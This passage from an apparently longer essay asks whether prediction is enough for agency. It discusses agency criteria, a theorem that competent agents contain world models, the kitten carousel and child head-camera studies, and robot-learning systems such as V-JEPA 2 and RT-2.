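Text often records results as well as opinions, though. In a log of computer commands and their output, the token after a command may be part of an error message that no person chose to write. Predicting that token means predicting what the computer will do. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to predict results, if the text records enough of them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) builds on this idea by training a language model to simulate the environments where AI agents work. The paper treats predicting the environment and choosing actions as two abilities, which developers can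 keep in separate systems or combine in one. It also notes that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions.

Sutton's point about goals is harder to answer with pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a model a standard of success, as it did for R1-Zero. In mathematics the standard is easy to apply because a program can check the answer. For most things people care about, someone has to decide what counts as success and find a way to measure it.

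### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros would not accept a reward chosen by developers as the model's own goal. They require three things of an autonomous agent:

| Condition | What it requires | How a bacterium meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings | It makes its own chemical components and the membrane around them |
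| Normativity | Its way of sustaining itself determines what is good or bad for it | Sugar keeps it going and some poisons destroy it |
| Interactional asymmetry | It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and adjusts them according to those norms | It swims towards sugar |

Agüera y Arcas also uses the bacterium as his simplest example, but he explains its behaviour by the predictions that natural selection preserved, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros explain it by what the bacterium must do to keep existing. They also allow for non-biological norms. A person's habits sustain one another too, and someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has reason to write a good paper even if it does nothing for her health.

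They judge that ChatGPT fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and because its activity doesn't change the trained model. It fails the second because developers supply its training objective and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It partly meets the third when software lets it use tools and respond to its own output, but it still needs someone's prompt to start. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without being an agent.

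Barandiaran and Almendros supported their argument with a claim that no longer holds, that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look for them. R1-Zero rechecked its equation without being prompted, and modern coding agents routinely revise their work after a failed test. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that correcting a mistake is different from being concerned about it, but then the system's behaviour no longer shows whether concern is missing.

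The individuality condition may also be too strict. A patient on life support does not maintain her own body, but she acts when she asks a nurse to open the window. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that she sustains herself as a person through her habits and commitments. That seems right, but it means an agent need not maintain its own body. A machine that kept revising and preserving its own habits might then qualify too. Today's language models mostly do not, because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

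They acknowledge that other theories require less for agency. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella draws an inference from a representation of the world. If agency requires only that, a language model can have it. The stricter conditions do not show that ChatGPT lacks intelligence, since a system might solve hard problems for other people's purposes. They are a bigger problem for Agüera y Arcas's broader definition of intelligence, the ability to predict and influence one's *own* future, because ChatGPT has little at stake in what happens to it.

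### What a competent agent must know

The argument that agency requires prediction is stronger than the argument that agency is only prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe which one it is in. In any given state, each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a broken machine. It counts as competent if its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible agent's.

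The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to find out how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. We could let the robot press a red button to choose the goal of the door opening at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or a blue button to choose the goal of it opening more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. We then repeat the offer with 31, 32 and so on in place of 30. If the door opens on 60% of pushes, the robot will switch from blue to red at about 60, so we can read the probability from the point where it switches.

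For a transition with probability p, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals with 51 sub-goals determine p to within 0.1, and goals with about 5,000 determine it to within 0.01. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must handle about twice as many sub-goals for the same accuracy. Long tasks therefore require an accurate model even if the agent often fails.

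The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can reach single-step goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits the earlier finding that a program can make legal moves in a board game without keeping track of the board.

They tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also improves on Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which a thermostat can satisfy by doing the same thing in every state.

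The proof covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas a coding agent sees a few files at a time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly hidden worlds. Here "contain" means that the probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's choices. This does not show that the agent represents them separately or uses them to plan.

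Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain how abilities such as planning and social understanding arose without any special pressure from social life. This goes beyond the theorem, which establishes what a competent agent must have learned but doesn't identify the problems that made animals competent.

The theorem supports the claim that an agent must learn to predict to be generally competent, but not the claim that learning to predict is enough. Richens and colleagues describe how an agent's goal, its model of the world and its behaviour are related. Their method recovers the model from the behaviour and the goal, and planning produces behaviour from the model and a goal. However, neither the goal nor the behaviour can be derived from the model alone.

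## Kittens, children and robots: learning with a body

An agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have a model of its world, but it might get that model by acting or just by watching. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein compared these two ways of learning in kittens. People who think a mind needs a body to learn still begin their argument with this experiment.

### The kitten carousel

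Held and Hein took ten pairs of kittens that had grown up in the dark. For three hours a day, they attached the two kittens in each pair to opposite ends of a bar that turned on a post, inside a lit drum with patterned walls. One kitten could walk, while the other sat in a small gondola that kept it from walking. Whenever the first kitten moved or turned, the apparatus moved the second in the same way, so both saw much the same changing scene.

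The researchers then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden did not seem to tell the two sides apart. They also failed to stretch out their paws when someone carried them towards a surface.

Held explained this by the link between movement and sight. When a kitten takes a step, its brain sends signals to its legs, and what the kitten sees changes in a particular way. With practice, it learns which change goes with which step. A kitten in the gondola sees the changes but has sent no signals to connect them with.

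He and Hein had found something similar in adults in 1958. People looked at one hand through a prism that shifted the image sideways, then marked where they saw the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the prism if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter had moved it or it had stayed still.

In a follow-up published in 1970, Hein and his colleagues had the same kitten both walk and ride, using a different eye for each. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. The ride had therefore not made the kitten generally weak or afraid to move.

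### What the carried kittens lacked

Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected in 1988 that the carried kittens had simply been bored. They let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had as much light and less to interest them could not. Walk's group concluded that kittens need to pay attention to a changing scene but do not need to walk.

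But the carried kittens were not wholly passive. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how their own movements changed what they saw. They also describe another reading of the original experiment, in which the carried kittens saw depth perfectly well and needed practice only to use it in walking.

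A newer version of the experiment put mice on large trackballs in front of screens. One mouse's walking controlled the pictures, and a second mouse got the same pictures and the same turns of the ball. The second mouse's visual cortex developed less well. This could be because it lacked control, or because it could still move its legs freely and those movements had no regular connection with the screen.

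Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested whether people perceive an object's width better when they control the movement used to sense it. Two blindfolded participants sat on either side of a box, each with a hand on a device that vibrated according to its distance from an object. A bar joined the devices, so when one person slid it, the other person's hand made the same movement and felt the same vibrations. Both had to say which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimetres across and the other 8. In 35 pairs, the researchers found no evidence that the people who controlled the bar perceived the widths better.

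This was a pilot study, and several participants said they had used strategies that did not involve sensing an object in space. The participants were also adults who had been moving about for twenty years. The result is compatible with the one from the kittens, because practice might be necessary to acquire a skill but make little difference afterwards.

The evidence supports the modest conclusion that animals learn to guide their movements by sight much better when they have some control over what they see. A carried kitten may well have learned to predict the next view of the drum, but it could not learn how moving its own legs would change that view, which it needed to know at the edge of the cliff.

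### The embodied objection

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) make a similar case against today's generative AI in *Generating meaning*. The group includes the predictive-processing theorists Karl Friston and Andy Clark, so the objection comes partly from people who put prediction at the centre of the mind. The group sees striking similarities between brains and generative AI, since both rely on models that could generate what they predict. But an animal's model helps keep it alive, so the model must capture what the animal will sense if it acts, and let the animal control what it senses. The animal tests the model every time it acts. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this constant testing, which systems that learn passively do not get, is essential to genuine understanding.

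To see why acting might matter so much, suppose a toy has a light and a tune that always start together. The light may be a button that sets off the tune, or a hidden timer may start both. A network could watch the toy a million times and predict it perfectly without finding out which is true. A toddler can find out by pressing the light while the toy is quiet and seeing whether the tune starts.

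This is a strong objection because it does not depend on a model failing any particular test. But a network that watched a video of the toddler pressing the light would learn the answer too, and people have written down the results of many experiments. A coding agent can also do experiments, by changing a line of a program and running it. So the objection applies fully to a system that only watches, but much less to one that can read about other people's actions and take some itself.

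Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, think that this sort of action is not enough. In their example, a language model asked to buy ripe avocados can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one and felt it give, so they call its understanding superficial. They cite recordings from mice in which almost every area of the cortex, including the sensory areas, responds to a movement the mouse is about to make. The motor areas send out copies of their commands, and the rest of the brain uses them to prepare for what the movement will feel like.

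A language model uses the same network to produce both actions and predictions, as tokens. It has no separate part that chooses an action and passes it to the part that predicts. Rao and colleagues propose splitting the network into a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and a policy, which picks the action. One advantage is that an agent given a new task could keep its world model and change only the policy.

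The avocado example shows that the model lacks an experience, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept of softness. The model may have learned that a soft avocado is riper, bruises easily and won't last the week. A shopper in thick gloves understands all this and still can't pick a good avocado, because she can't feel how soft it is.

### Fitting an abstraction to the case at hand

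Some philosophers and cognitive scientists regard biological intelligence as a form of accurate prediction but argue that adaptive behaviour takes more than prediction. They argue that an abstraction is of no practical use until the animal has filled in the details of its situation, a process they call re-concretisation. The animal recognises a general pattern it knows from other places, works out the particulars through direct contact with the new situation, and corrects itself as it goes.

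Northwestern crows, for instance, hide food from other crows beside rocks, in clumps of grass and in river banks. The idea is the same each time, but a crow has to handle grass differently from mud. Similarly, a ballet dancer who takes up salsa already has balance and timing, and adapts them as she feels her partner lead. A language model could explain the steps but has no sense of momentum to adapt.

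On this account, an accurate prediction must be both true (right on average) and precise (narrow enough to act on). Suppose a robot is about to lift a jug that weighs 1.5 kilograms. If it predicts a weight between 0 and 3 kilograms, it is right on average but can't decide how hard to grip. If it predicts 500 grams, give or take 10, it is precise but wrong. Lifting the jug a little would correct either prediction. Errors also make animals waste energy. A tick drops from its plant when it smells a chemical that mammals give off, and if it misses, it has to climb back up.

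Defenders of this view think that language models lose detail as they gain generality, because training averages over so many cases. Some details may be lost this way, but models can also repeat rare passages word for word, so averaging cannot be all that training does. A coding agent also does something very like re-concretisation when it applies a standard method to an unfamiliar program, reads the error message and adjusts.

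Their evidence from puzzles soon became outdated. They cited the ARC tests as easy for humans and hard for machines. In these tests, the solver works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the best model scored about 0.5% when this version was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published that September, reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on the foundation's standard set-up.

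A system without a body can therefore learn to adapt what it knows to new situations, at least in software. Learning to dance with a partner or handle a jug is harder, because the details that matter are forces, and nobody has written most of them down.

### One child's head camera

If people learn what words mean only by acting, a system that only watches should not be able to learn them. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested this with recordings from a camera that a baby wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They had 61 hours of video, covering about 1% of his waking hours, and transcripts of about 37,500 things people said to or near him.

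One part of their model turns a frame of the video into a list of numbers, and the other part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the words occurred together and less alike if they did not. The model has no rules about objects or grammar, and it never acts.

The researchers tested the new model as psychologists test small children, by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures to choose from. It chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained with the words and frames shuffled scored about the same as guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. On clean photographs of objects that the child had never seen, the new model's score dropped to 35%.

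This is good evidence that a learner can connect some words with things by watching and listening alone. It only partly counters the octopus argument, because the model had pictures as well as words. The words it learned were also mostly names of things that stay still long enough to look at.

The child also turned towards what interested him, picked things up and brought them close to his face, and his parents talked about what he was holding. The camera recorded the results of his actions, so the model was in effect like the kitten in the gondola, whose view depended on the other kitten's walking. A camera fixed to the kitchen ceiling would have been a harder test, since a ball would often have been tiny and at the edge of the picture when somebody said "ball".

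Choosing a picture is also a different skill from the one the carried kittens lacked. The model can tell a ball from a cot, but nothing in its training would help it catch a ball.

### How much language a child hears

The model had very little to learn from, and children still seem far ahead of language models at learning from little data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child has met roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or something like 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as much.

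The gap shows that pretraining gets much less out of each word than a child does, but not that the child's body makes the difference. Children also have brains that evolution has shaped, and parents who answer them and adjust what they say. Some of the extra text also went toward knowledge that the child doesn't have, since Llama 3 can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in several languages and no 13-year-old can.

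A fairer comparison holds the amount of text fixed. In the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023, the winning models did well on grammar tests after training on at most 100 million words, though some went over the same text many times. This suggests that learning grammar, at least, does not require trillions of words.

Yann LeCun explains the gap by everything a child sees. In his talks he reckons that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that about two million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes at roughly a byte a second each:

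2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so the byte count overstates how much information the child receives. Children born blind also learn to speak well, which shows that children don't need large amounts of visual data to learn language from so few words. This does not refute the embodied view, because blind children still have touch, hearing and a body to explore with.

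### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, a well-known critic of language models, wrote in a 2016 paper with Mikael Henaff and three other colleagues that "the essence of intelligence is the ability to predict". He objects specifically to predicting tokens and to predicting every pixel of a video.

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that must predict a single frame, and is penalized for every wrong pixel, does best by drawing a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball will roll only one way. It also wastes capacity on details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree behind the ball.

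In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed predicting abstract features instead. An encoder turns the system's input into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers for a missing or future part of that input. If the encoder omits the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to predict them. He calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

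Training only for accurate prediction can fail because the easiest features to predict are ones that never change. If an encoder turned every video into a row of zeros, the predictor would always be right, but the features would contain no information about the video. This is another form of the dark room problem. Engineers avoid it by adding something to the training besides accurate prediction. One common way is to take the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training algorithm doesn't adjust directly.

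The contrast with language models is less sharp than LeCun's wording suggests. A language model can be seen as a very limited world model, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. Some models already fall between that and a JEPA, predicting several tokens at once or their own next internal state, as in the work on taxi routes. Training data is harder to get for models closer to LeCun's end. Text is available in enormous quantities, while recordings that include actions as well as pictures usually have to come from somebody operating a robot.

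### A robot arm that plans

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tried to keep that second kind of data to a minimum. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements. The new predictor learned to predict the features of the next image from the current image and a movement.

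To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new position. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. The encoder turns the present camera image and the goal picture into features.
2. The software proposes many short sequences of movements, and the predictor works out the features that each would lead to.
3. The software keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal and tries variations on them.
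4. The arm carries out the first movement of the best sequence and the camera takes a new image.

The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arm always reached a given position. The other results were more mixed:

| Task | With a cup | With a box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp it | 65% | 25% |
| Move it while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and put it somewhere else | 80% | 65% |

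The robot attempted each task only a few times, so small differences in the results mean little. It had extra pictures of the intermediate stages for the last task, which may be why it did better there than at grasping alone. Its performance also depended on the camera's position.

In the same tests, planning each movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with a model that generates whole video frames. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting features is more practical for acting, though the comparison covers only two systems.

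Like the design that Rao and colleagues recommend, this one has one part that predicts what an action will do and another that chooses the action. The model's training also bears on the kittens, because watching alone was not enough. A million hours of watching taught the model a good deal about how things look and move, but it could not plan anything until it had learned from recordings that included movements. It needed surprisingly few of these, so most of its learning seems to have come from watching. The arms in the two laboratories needed no practice of their own for these simple tasks.

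A person supplied the goal picture, just as people supplied the anti-aircraft predictor's targets. In LeCun's 2022 design, a separate module sets goals by scoring how undesirable each predicted state is. Some of that scoring is built in, much as hunger and pain are in animals.

### Robots that start from a language model

Other engineers have kept token prediction and used it to control robots. For *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with models that Google had trained on text and pictures from the web. They divided the robot hand's range of movement in each direction into 256 steps and wrote each step as a token. Then they trained the models further on a mixture of web data and demonstrations by people operating robots. The resulting models could answer a question about a photograph in words or respond to an instruction by moving the robot.

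RT-2 gained useful knowledge from the web. Told to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, though no demonstration had included that instruction. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the web training. It could use the movements in the demonstrations for new purposes, but it did not learn new movements, such as wiping a table or tying a knot, by reading about them.

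The model learned from text and pictures what a dinosaur is and which object an instruction refers to, but it had to learn from robot data how to close a gripper round the dinosaur. This is roughly the division the embodied objection would lead one to expect. However, the model learned from the robot data by next-token prediction too, so controlling a body required different data but not a different kind of learning.

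As with all imitation, small errors can lead a robot trained on demonstrations into positions that no demonstrator was ever in. The American company Physical Intelligence addressed this problem in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA is a vision-language-action model, such as RT-2. The company's robots first learned from demonstrations and then practised. People stepped in to correct some mistakes, and a second network estimated how close each attempt was to success, so training could favour movements that had gone better than expected.

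According to the company, practice more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company's figures cover only a few chosen tasks, but it is plausible that practice helped, because a robot that repeatedly fumbles a coffee filter collects data on mistakes that a skilled demonstrator wouldn't make.

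A robot could therefore attempt such tasks using only inherited knowledge and people's demonstrations, and practice made it more reliable. But engineers can copy what one robot has learned to every other robot with the same arms, whereas each of Held and Hein's kittens had to do its own walking to learn.
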